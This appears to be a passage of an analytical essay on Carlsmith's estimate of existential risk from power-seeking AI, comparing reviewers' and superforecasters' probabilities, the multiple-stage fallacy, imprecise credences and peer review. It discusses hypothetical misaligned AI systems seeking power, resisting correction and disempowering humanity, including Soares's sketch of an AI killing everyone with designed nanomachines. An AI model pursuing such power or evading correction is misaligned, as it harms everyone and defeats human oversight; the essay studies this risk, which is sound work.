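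The written comments also don't explain the numbers very well. Levinstein and Thorstad both questioned the link between intelligence and power-seeking, yet Levinstein put 65% on alignment difficulty and Thorstad put 0.1%. Thorstad's published objection removes a reason to believe that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but a credence of one in a thousand also requires some reason to think the claim is false.

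### The other eight reviewers

The non-philosophers disagreed about as widely as the philosophers. An anonymous academic computer scientist gave a total below 0.001%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave one above 77%. The other totals came from Garfinkel (0.4%), Leopold Aschenbrenner (0.5%), an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team (2%), Neel Nanda (9%), Eli Lifland (30%) and Daniel Kokotajlo (65%). The median for this group is between 2% and 9%, and the median for the four philosophers is between 2% and 3.5%. The reviewers were few and chosen by invitation, so these figures are not evidence that philosophers differ from everyone else.

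The computer scientist's credence that disempowerment would be a catastrophe was far below 0.1%, but Carlsmith noted that this reviewer might have misread the premise. If so, Thorstad would be the only one of the twelve reviewers whose overall probability was clearly tiny.

Reviewers sometimes reached the same total for opposite reasons. The software engineer and Wallace both gave 2%, but the engineer was 90% confident that APS systems would be possible by 2070. The engineer was optimistic because they gave high-impact failures a probability of 10%, compared with Wallace's 95%. They expected smaller accidents to warn developers in time. A decade of fast AI progress ought to worry someone with Wallace's credences a great deal, but it would hardly affect someone with the engineer's.

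Aschenbrenner's total is also low because he gave only 50% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He thought that a system nobody had managed to correct would probably be only subtly misaligned, and that its values might even be better than human ones. Tarsney gave the premise 80% for a related reason.

Soares explained his high figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used a three-premise version of the argument from an appendix to Carlsmith's report. Its premises are that APS systems become possible by 2070, that alignment is much harder than misalignment, and that misaligned systems then disempower people on a catastrophic scale. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected.

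These numbers reflect a belief that high-quality thinking is enough to give a machine overwhelming power. Soares imagined an AI system that understood proteins well enough to design microscopic machines, which would spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. A system that got 90% of the way to such a design would not have 90% of the power, so he did not expect a long series of small disasters that people could learn from.

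Carlsmith was not sure that technology works like this. He pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and that it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also found stories of AI takeover harder to tell without microscopic machines, engineered diseases or an unlimited ability to hack computers. Soares replied that such abilities were easily enough to support the argument. This exchange has little bearing on the disagreement between Levinstein and Thorstad, which is more about what AI systems would try to do than what they could do.

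Soares also used his own concept of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, so his 77% and Carlsmith's 5% are not estimates of exactly the same thing. He warned that this difference might explain part of their disagreement.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, because he had made his estimates quickly and had not properly allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky criticized the Carlsmith report for this fallacy, in which splitting a claim into many steps tends to make the overall probability too low.

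Part of the problem is that people avoid extreme numbers. A reader who never gives any premise more than 90% cannot get a total above 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence. One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that a creative person could add dozens of silly premises, such as that the universe has not collapsed in the meantime. Ten such premises would cut the total by about a tenth if a reader were too modest to give any of them more than 99%.

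Each credence should assume that all the earlier premises are true. The other, less obvious part of the problem is that people may not adjust their picture of the world enough when they make that assumption.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have a 90% chance of being true. If AI systems are easy to control, each has a 10% chance. In either case, the three are independent of one another. Each premise considered alone then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Multiplying three of these gives 0.6%, but the correct probability that all three are true is 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 7.4%, which is more than twelve times as high. When the reader reaches disempowerment, she is already assuming that the first two premises are true, which would be unlikely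 if AI systems were easy to control. Her credence in disempowerment should therefore have risen from 18% to 82%.

Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment may reflect this fallacy. It is conditional on alignment having turned out to be very difficult, which he thought almost impossible, and on power-seeking AI systems having already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone with his views would be astonished by such a world and would have to rethink a lot. But he may have had a separate reason for the figure, such as believing that people would fight back hard after so much damage. In any case, the fallacy cannot explain most of his disagreement with Levinstein. Raising his 0.5% to Levinstein's 50% would still leave his total at only about 0.002%. The largest part of the gap comes from his 0.1% for alignment difficulty, which he did not reach by multiplying probabilities.

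In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argued that Carlsmith's framing, which splits catastrophe into steps, may systematically push readers towards low estimates of the risk, because it asks how people might avoid catastrophe rather than how they might reach a position where catastrophe is very unlikely. Soares had a similar concern. If survival requires four things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 41%. Splitting either catastrophe or survival into steps can make it look unlikely, so the method can bias pessimists as well as optimists.

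Carlsmith accepted that the worry was real, but in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he did not think the solution was to stop splitting claims into parts. His version with three premises also came to about 5%, so halving the number of steps did not change his answer. This is a weak test, since he already knew the longer version's result. A better test is whether people who multiplied their credences would have given a different number if asked directly for the overall probability.

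Two of the reviewers had overall estimates higher than the product of their credences in the argument's steps. Garfinkel's credences multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him a little because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased him downwards, even if the argument really does require many things to happen, and Carlsmith agreed. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. The higher estimates are about five times the product for Garfinkel and 1.5 times for Kokotajlo. If Carlsmith's 5% needed a similar correction, the right figure might be between about 8% and 25%. That would be a large change for anyone deciding how to spend money on AI safety, though it is small compared with the differences between the reviewers.

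### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid for a much more organised set of estimates from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The company Good Judgment recruits them for clients. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, first proposed that superforecasters review the Carlsmith report. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed in 2022, and says its contract with Good Judgment was worth $231,000.

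Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, read the report and answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers. They first worked alone, in September 2022, and then discussed their forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. The final round closed in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

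| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | After discussion, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but far less worried about what would follow. Their final-round probabilities for those three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. Like Thorstad, they doubted that power-seeking systems would permanently disempower humanity, but their median probability for alignment difficulty is 580 times Thorstad's.

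Good Judgment also asked them about the multiple-stage fallacy: whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed much from the probability they would have given directly. The medians can't answer this, because different people are in the middle for different premises, so the median total need not equal the product of the medians. In 2023 the medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, well below the median total of 1%, which is consistent with the fallacy, but in 2022 they multiply to 0.9%, well above the median total of 0.3%.

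One superforecaster in the expert group gave six credences that multiply to 0.4% but an overall probability of 15%. Another gave credences that multiply to less than 0.01% but an overall probability of 5%. Perhaps they counted routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or did not treat each credence as conditional on the ones before. Professional forecasters also had trouble with the definitions. A third superforecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them.

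The superforecasters also answered some simpler questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Their medians were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of about 2.4%, over a much longer period than Carlsmith's estimate covers. The 40% is half their figure for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith noted that the two definitions differ, so the answers can be consistent, but he left open whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

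Thorstad's total of 0.00002% looks less eccentric beside the individual forecasts, since three of the superforecasters who worked alone in 2022 gave even lower totals. When Carlsmith first published the reviews, one commenter reported having "guffawed" at Thorstad's figure and recommended calibration practice, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. Another answered that very low credences are not wrong in principle, because a person who spreads credence over millions of possibilities has to give most of them very little, but also found some of the figures ridiculous.

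Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust their track record on such long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer to their 40% on the final premise, because he regarded it as largely a question of ethics. But he accepted that their lower estimate had to make him at least a little less worried if a higher one would have made him more worried.

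## Whether such probabilities rest on anything

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing by counting crashes among millions of other drivers. Carlsmith had no such data when he put 40% on the premise that power-seeking AI systems, having done a trillion dollars of damage, would go on to disempower nearly everyone. There are no past AI takeovers to count, and no theory of how advanced AI systems behave that both sides accept. He also couldn't improve his judgment by checking how earlier estimates of this kind had turned out. A critic could suspect that the 40% mostly reflects Carlsmith's temperament. He lends this suspicion some support in a footnote, where he writes that his central estimate of the total risk varied between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on what he happened to be thinking about.

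Waiting until 2070 would not settle much either. If a catastrophe has happened by then, probably nobody will be comparing forecasts. If none has happened, the result will favour Thorstad's estimate by a factor of only about 1.05, because Carlsmith's original 5% implies a 95% chance of that outcome and Thorstad's 0.00002% implies a chance of almost 100%.

People who say that such probabilities rest on nothing may mean that the numbers are too precise, because the evidence supports a wide range and cannot distinguish 40% from 30%. They may mean that there is no evidence, so even a range would be a guess. Or they may object to putting any number on such a question, because a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Giving a range answers only the first objection.

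### The case for rough numbers

Carlsmith did not claim to be forecasting in a strict sense. He thought his premises were too vague for a prediction market and asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gave them because readers would have learned less about what he believed from a phrase such as "significant risk". Two people could agree that a risk is significant when one means 1% and the other 30%. Levinstein and Thorstad made similar comments about power-seeking, and readers could see how far apart they were only from their numbers.

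The instructions to reviewers explained subjective probability by comparing bets. In Open Philanthropy's example, someone thinks Kanye West is less than 10% likely to be the next president if she would rather win $10,000 for rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die than for West being elected. By the same test, a credence of 40% in disempowerment means that she would be equally happy with a prize for disempowerment or a prize for rolling a 1, 2, 3 or 4, assuming she could collect either one. This gives the number a clear meaning but doesn't supply any evidence for it, because a person who knows nothing about a question can still say which bet she prefers.

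Carlsmith's reasons for his six numbers vary in strength. His 65% for timelines draws on other Open Philanthropy investigations and on expert opinion. For alignment difficulty, he gives considerations on both sides but admits he finds the comparison in that premise hard to think about. He had not thought very much about the 95% for catastrophe. He would also add a percentage point or two to the total for scenarios that don't fit the premises, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

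Richard Yetter Chappell has defended rough numbers more aggressively. His *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* is mainly about charities that try to reduce shrimp suffering. Chappell argues that people who refuse to quantify some kinds of value still have to decide where to give, and that whatever they leave out in effect counts for zero. The argument also applies to a foundation choosing between malaria and AI safety. If it declines to estimate the risk from AI and spends everything on malaria, its money goes where it would have gone if it had judged the risk negligible.

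One commenter objected that "quantified" analyses are often just vibes with a number attached, and preferred causes backed by strong evidence, such as randomised trials. Chappell agreed that it is reasonable to discount poorly supported numbers, and said he was arguing only against refusing in principle to quantify. Another commenter defended the numbers, arguing that putting a number on a vague feeling makes it easier for other people to criticise.

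Anthony DiGiovanni, who also commented, suggested suspending judgement about the overall consequences and deciding on some other basis. For example, a donor might give to malaria charities because she thinks she has a special duty to people who are ill now, without taking a view about AI. Refusing to give a probability therefore does not always mean treating it as zero. But this option is less useful to a foundation that wants to compare causes by how much good they do.

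Thorstad avoids giving personal probabilities in academic papers. He explained in an online discussion that he does not think his arguments justify any particular figure, and that referees would rightly make him remove one. However, he gave six probabilities when Open Philanthropy asked for them.

### Thorstad and Chappell on small probabilities

In late 2025, Thorstad and Chappell disagreed about how much a small probability can justify when there is little evidence for it. Their subject was longtermism, not the Carlsmith report, and they focused on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Longtermists who think the present risk is high need something like this hypothesis, because if the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe only gives humanity a little time before the next.

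Thorstad argued in 2022 that the hypothesis was probably false and that the arguments for it were inconclusive. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) replied that a hypothesis can be probably false and still determine what people should do. For example, preventing a catastrophe could be worth 1 unit if the hypothesis is false and a million units if it is true.

| Credence in the hypothesis | Value from the case where it is true | Total expected value |
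|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | about 10,001 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 101 |
| One in a million | 1 | about 2 |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | about 1.001 |

Someone who is 99% confident that the stakes are low still gets an expected value about ten thousand times higher than the low-stakes figure. Her confidence makes little difference until her credence in the high-stakes case falls to around one in a million. Chappell concludes that people should spread their credence over several models instead of calculating expected value from the one they find most likely, and that they should look hardest at the models with high stakes. He allows an exception where an equally credible chance of an equally large loss would cancel the gain.

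Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (December 2025) criticises this way of arguing. Thorstad thinks that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. In what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, a longtermist answers neither point, but gives the hypothesis a probability such as 1% and argues that the stakes are large enough for even that to suffice.

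Thorstad's main objection is that anyone can invent high-stakes hypotheses. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth having, and critics answered that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad adds a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks we should answer such a hypothesis by arguing that it is implausible, which requires the kind of argument the gambit leaves out.

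He also argues that most strong claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they compete with one another. The probabilities of a thousand mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 0.1%, and no more than a hundred of them can reach 1%. The versions of the time of perils that make the future enormously valuable combine four claims: that risk this century is perhaps 10–20%, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Someone who gave each claim a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the combination a chance of one in ten thousand.

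This argument shows that most of the thousand hypotheses are improbable, but not which ones. One of them could have a 30% probability if the others had less. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. The time of perils is also much less specific than the time of carols, since risk could be high and then low in many ways.

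An exchange beneath Chappell's post partly supports Thorstad on how much the hypothesis has to assume. The commenter Toby Crisford worked out that the expected value of the future can be infinite even without a sudden fall in risk, as long as the risk in the *N*th century shrinks roughly as 1/*N*. For instance, if the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is 1/(*N* + 1). The expected number of centuries then grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only about 20 over the first billion centuries. Unless each century is worth far more than the last, risk must fall faster than this for the future to have astronomical value on any realistic timescale.

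Thorstad's last objection is that each use of the gambit greatly shrinks the advantage longtermists can claim for a project. Suppose a longtermist project looks ten billion times better than its rivals but needs five separate assumptions to hold, and its defender has to fall back on a 1% chance for each. This divides the advantage by a hundred five times, which leaves nothing of it. Thorstad thinks longtermists might be able to use the gambit once and keep some advantage, but probably not a dozen times.

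Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had offered the 1% as an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis somewhat credible, not to persuade those who thought its probability negligible. His point was that Thorstad had moved from "probably false" to doubting the value of reducing existential risk, when the question was whether the probability was negligible. He also rejected the idea that one side must prove its case while the other's starting assumptions count as justified by default. He found several of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, such as his apparent confidence that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years. Thorstad answered that he had called the arguments inconclusive so that readers could decide for themselves how low the probability should be.

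Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and a hypothesis that is probably false can matter a great deal. But he also accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small credence when they sincerely think it deserves one, which is how he would dismiss a stranger who promised him astronomical rewards for his wallet. The dispute is then about whether the time of perils deserves something like 1% or something like 10⁻¹⁵, and neither post gives much guidance on how to tell. A burden of proof, which lets a court acquit someone when the evidence is poor, does not help a foundation with this question, because deciding not to fund AI safety is also a bet.

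### What carries over to the Carlsmith report

Carlsmith argued for each premise before giving it a probability, and did not use the gambit of asking readers to accept a small probability because the stakes were high. His figure also matters without assumptions about the far future. If disempowerment killed about eight billion people, a 5% chance of it would mean 400 million expected deaths, and Thorstad's 0.00002% would mean about 1,600. A foundation that cared only about people now alive would act very differently on those two numbers, so it would need to know what they were based on.

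Some philosophers think that people may ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, however high the stakes. Thorstad notes that Condorcet suggested a threshold of around one in a hundred thousand, Borel suggested one in a million, and Bradley Monton recently proposed a far lower one. Carlsmith's estimate is well above all three, so none of them would allow someone who accepts it to ignore the risk. Someone who accepts Thorstad's estimate could ignore the risk on Condorcet's or Borel's view, because it is below both of their thresholds.

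Thorstad's point about specific hypotheses has more force here. Carlsmith says his argument feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his numbers, but only "hazily".

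### Ranges instead of single numbers

Many philosophers who study rational belief think that a person's credence can be imprecise, meaning a range instead of a single number. For example, someone who has never seen a badly bent coin land has no reason to favour heads over tails, so she might put 50% on heads, just as she would for a fair coin. But she knows the odds only for the fair coin, and a range of, say, 30% to 70% for the bent one expresses this difference.

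Carlsmith's total becomes very imprecise if each of his premises is even moderately so. Allowing 15 percentage points on either side of his figures for the first five premises, and five points on either side for the last, gives ranges such as 50–80% for timelines and 25–55% for disempowerment. None of these ranges looks extravagant, but multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.9% and multiplying the highest gives 18%, about twenty times as much. Carlsmith's own range was wider still, going up to 40%.

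A wide range can still be useful. If a foundation thinks AI safety is worth funding whenever the risk is above 0.5%, it doesn't need to know where in this range the true figure lies. If its threshold is 5%, it can't decide from the range alone.

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do in the second situation. Suppose someone can choose between $50 and a bet that pays $100 if the bent coin lands heads. If her probability for heads ranges from 30% to 70%, the bet is worth between $30 and $70 to her, so neither option is clearly better. Raising the $50 to $51 doesn't settle the choice, although it would if she thought the two options exactly equal. DiGiovanni uses this feature of imprecise credences against Chappell, who had argued that if some models imply that we know nothing about the far future and others imply that an action is likely to help, we should act on the second group.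 DiGiovanni answers that if our estimate of the action's value ranges from very bad to very good, a small increase from the more hopeful models may still leave it ranging from bad to good.

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks rational credences must be single numbers. His argument uses two bets on the same hypothesis, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if her credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, so she seems free to turn both down and forgo the $5. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that she should treat the two offers as a single choice, in which taking both bets is better than taking neither. Elga objects that refusing the second bet would then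 be irrational merely because of an earlier offer that is now over.

Even if Elga is wrong, one person's range would leave out much of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. A foundation that asked one expert for a range would learn little about that disagreement.

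### What could anchor a number

Carlsmith can draw on history for some evidence about individual premises. To show how much a trillion dollars of damage is, he notes that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl disaster about $770 billion, and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. As evidence that people might bring misbehaving AI systems under control, he points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have avoided human cloning. But climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

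These cases are mixed evidence about how well societies respond to dangerous technology, and none of them involves a technology that might try to prevent people from correcting it. They make it reasonable to avoid a probability of disempowerment near 0% or 100%, but they can't show that 40% is a better estimate than 20%.

Forecasters' early predictions about the speed of AI progress were poor, which makes it harder to trust their probabilities on the basis of their record. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, including MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores were in the "far right tail" of the forecasters' predictions. By the second year, according to the same review, machine-learning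 researchers had improved, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the experts as having done even worse than the forecasters, so it is not clear that either group deserves more trust. It adds that machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

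The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants and 172 questions. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the AI results that happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
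|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters underestimated some technologies but were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple program that predicted no change.

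More recent short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for the year with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best AI system got 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the result was 20 points above their forecast.

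In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The test was weak, because the groups differed little in accuracy and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, it means we can't dismiss the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk just because they underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their mistake was about capability, but the superforecasters who reviewed the Carlsmith report disagreed with him mainly about what APS systems would do and whether people could stop them, which scores on mathematics tests don't measure.

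Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Each of Carlsmith's premises after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so nobody can score its probability unless those come true. A good record on elections is some reason to listen to a forecaster, human or AI, about disempowerment, but nobody knows how much of the skill carries over.

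### The critics' own low figures

Carlsmith's 40% is hard to justify, but so are Thorstad's 0.5% for the same premise and his 0.1% for alignment difficulty, for the same reasons. Thorstad also has no past cases to count and no record of successful forecasts about AI takeover.

Thorstad could answer that strong and specific claims have low probabilities by default. That is reasonable for the full story of a permanent AI takeover by 2070, but less convincing for the alignment premise, to which he gave his lowest probability. Either safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones or they won't, and engineers have often found it much harder to make a machine safe than to make it work. One can doubt the premise without giving it a starting probability of one in a thousand.

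Chappell's point about model uncertainty also counts most against very small estimates. Suppose someone who accepts Thorstad's figures thinks there is a 1% chance that his whole approach is mistaken, and that in that case Wallace's 2% would be about right. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 2%, or 0.02%, to the person's estimate, which is a thousand times Thorstad's total. Thorstad's total might equally be too high, but correcting that could lower it by no more than 0.00002 percentage points, because a probability can't fall below zero. To keep the estimate near Thorstad's figure, the person would have to be more than 99.99% sure that Thorstad had not made a mistake of the first kind.

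## Peer review, funding and the independence of reviewers

Nobody can check Carlsmith's credences against past cases, so readers depend on other people having examined his reasoning carefully. In universities, most of this scrutiny happens through peer review, in which a journal asks specialists to identify a paper's faults and advise the editor on whether to publish it. In June 2023 Thorstad argued that Open Philanthropy's reports had avoided such scrutiny, even though the foundation had commissioned outside reviews.

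Thorstad's criticism extended to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Its members publish much of their research on blogs and forums, where anyone can comment and work needs no approval before it is posted. Thorstad thought Open Philanthropy's reviews were better than this process but still a poor substitute for a journal's. Most people would not read a physics paper by someone who had no training in physics and never meant to publish in a journal. He saw no reason to apply a lower standard to research on how to help others.

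### How the commissioned reviews worked

The table sets the features of journal review that Thorstad considers important beside what Open Philanthropy did for the Carlsmith report.

| | Typical journal | Carlsmith report |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Independent of the author | The author's employer |
| Timing | Reviews come before publication | Ten reviews appeared eight months after the April 2021 draft, and two more in 2022 and 2023 |
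| Choice of reviewers | An editor picks two or more specialists | The foundation picked at least thirteen people, not all of them academics |
| Anonymity | The author does not know who the reviewers are | The author received their answers by default; two withheld their names from the public |
| Changes | The editor can insist on them | Reviewers could only suggest them |
| Rejection | The editor can refuse to publish | No reviewer or outside editor could stop publication |
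| Access | Readers rarely see the reviews | Anyone can read twelve of them |

Thorstad's complaint that reviewers lack academic credentials does not fit this case very well, and he made it less strongly about foundations than about forums. At least six of the thirteen reviewers were academics: the four philosophers, a computer scientist and an economist. According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the economist wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format. It is also hard to say whom a journal editor would have asked instead, because no established academic discipline specialised in AI takeovers.

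Some reviewers were closer to the author than an editor would probably have liked. Garfinkel wrote in his review that he already knew many of the report's points from earlier drafts or from talking to Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy also told reviewers that Carlsmith would be happy to answer their questions by email or on a call. Such contact helps prevent misunderstandings, which matters for a report with so many definitions, but makes it harder for reviewers to stay detached.

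The foundation's instructions mostly support what Thorstad says about anonymity. The foundation told reviewers that it would share their answers with Carlsmith by default, and asked anyone who commented on the draft itself to put their name on their copy. However, reviewers could email confidential comments to the staff member running the process. Journals commonly let referees do something similar, by sending the editor comments that the author will not see. Here, confidentiality could protect a reviewer from offending Carlsmith, but not from offending the foundation, which had commissioned the review and might have more work to offer.

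Two reviewers, a software engineer and the computer scientist, chose not to be named publicly. Thorstad's theory is that reviewers soften their criticism when they expect committed effective altruists to read it. If so, the more sceptical reviewers might be more likely to ask for anonymity. Both of these reviewers gave estimates of the total risk in the lower half of the twelve, but this is very weak evidence, because two reviewers picked at random would both be in the lower half almost a quarter of the time. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of all under his own name, and the foundation published it. This shows that a reviewer could be harsh, although someone with less secure prospects might have been more cautious.

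The most serious difference from journal peer review is that nobody could require Carlsmith to revise his report. Open Philanthropy told reviewers it wanted their answers to improve "the next version of the report", and Carlsmith replied to many of their comments in detail. But Garfinkel and Thorstad both found the case for instrumental convergence unconvincing, and a journal editor with those two reviews would probably have asked him to rewrite that part before publication. Carlsmith instead gave a clearer account in a later essay.

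Thorstad also wrote that he had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after bad reviews, though he allowed that it might have happened occasionally. The power to scrap a report matters less for a foundation than for a journal. A journal can spare its readers a bad paper by rejecting it, but if Open Philanthropy had scrapped the Carlsmith report, it could still have made grants based on the same beliefs, and outsiders would have found it harder to see why. Publishing the report with the objections attached is more useful to them. The front page of Carlsmith's report has a link to the reviews, including those by the superforecasters, just above the abstract.

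### Evidence that peer review works

Thorstad wants peer review mainly because, in his words, "the system works." He cites a survey by Mark Ware in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their own last published paper. Researchers have built their careers within this system, so their support for it is unsurprising. Their reports about their own papers are more useful, because they describe something the researchers saw happen.

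Thorstad also cites a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 research projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of experts had scored each proposal before the NIH funded it. Li and Agha compared these scores with the number of papers and patents each project produced, and with how often other researchers cited the papers.

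Panels might simply have given good scores to successful scientists, who would have published successful papers anyway. To rule this out, the study compared applicants with similar publication records, previous grants, degrees and institutions. Among these applicants, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points on a hundred-point scale) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The panels had apparently noticed something about the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs.

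A second team, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), found in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* that the scores were much less helpful for choosing between good proposals. They reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH had become much more selective and now rarely funded anything below that range. Among these grants, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in how productive the projects were. If the NIH could have afforded only half of them and had chosen by score, a project in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the choice had been random. About one in six of the projects with the best possible score received no citations.

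Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top fifth of applications and then distribute the money among them at random. But they also note general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. That ability is more relevant to the Carlsmith report, because Open Philanthropy needed to know whether the argument had a serious flaw, not whether the report was slightly better than another one on AI.

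Referees at journals have an easier task, because they can read the finished work. Thorstad cites David Card and Stefano DellaVigna's study of four leading economics journals, which found that the more strongly referees recommended a submitted paper, the more citations it later received. An earlier version of the study, *What do Editors Maximize?* (2017), also reports that when referees thought equally well of two papers, the one by the more widely published author usually got more citations. Card and DellaVigna asked specialists how many citations matched pairs of papers deserved, and the answers gave no sign that people cite famous economists too much. Referees and editors seem to have been holding well-known authors to a higher standard in order to help lesser-known ones.

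Both studies measure quality mainly by counting citations, which is a poor test for a report like Carlsmith's. Critics cite a report to attack it, and a vivid prediction of catastrophe may attract more citations than a careful argument that nothing much will happen. The studies provide some reason to think that referees can recognise work that other researchers will find valuable, but very little evidence on whether referees could have told that a 40% credence should have been 4%.

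### Philosophers who would publish first

Some philosophers doubt that review before publication is worthwhile in any field. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright argue that journals should abolish it. Researchers would post their papers online when they judged them ready, as many physicists already do, and other researchers would decide which ones deserved attention. Heesen and Bright consider how this would affect scientists' incentives and behaviour, and whether people would learn more. They find that the effects would be good or neutral wherever the present evidence allows a reasonably confident judgement, though some of the effects they cannot judge might be bad.

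*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), a reply in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, argues that Heesen and Bright overlook three things: the drawbacks of the transition to their system, some ways in which review before publication helps to avoid bias, and the disadvantages of having many more published papers, which their system would produce.

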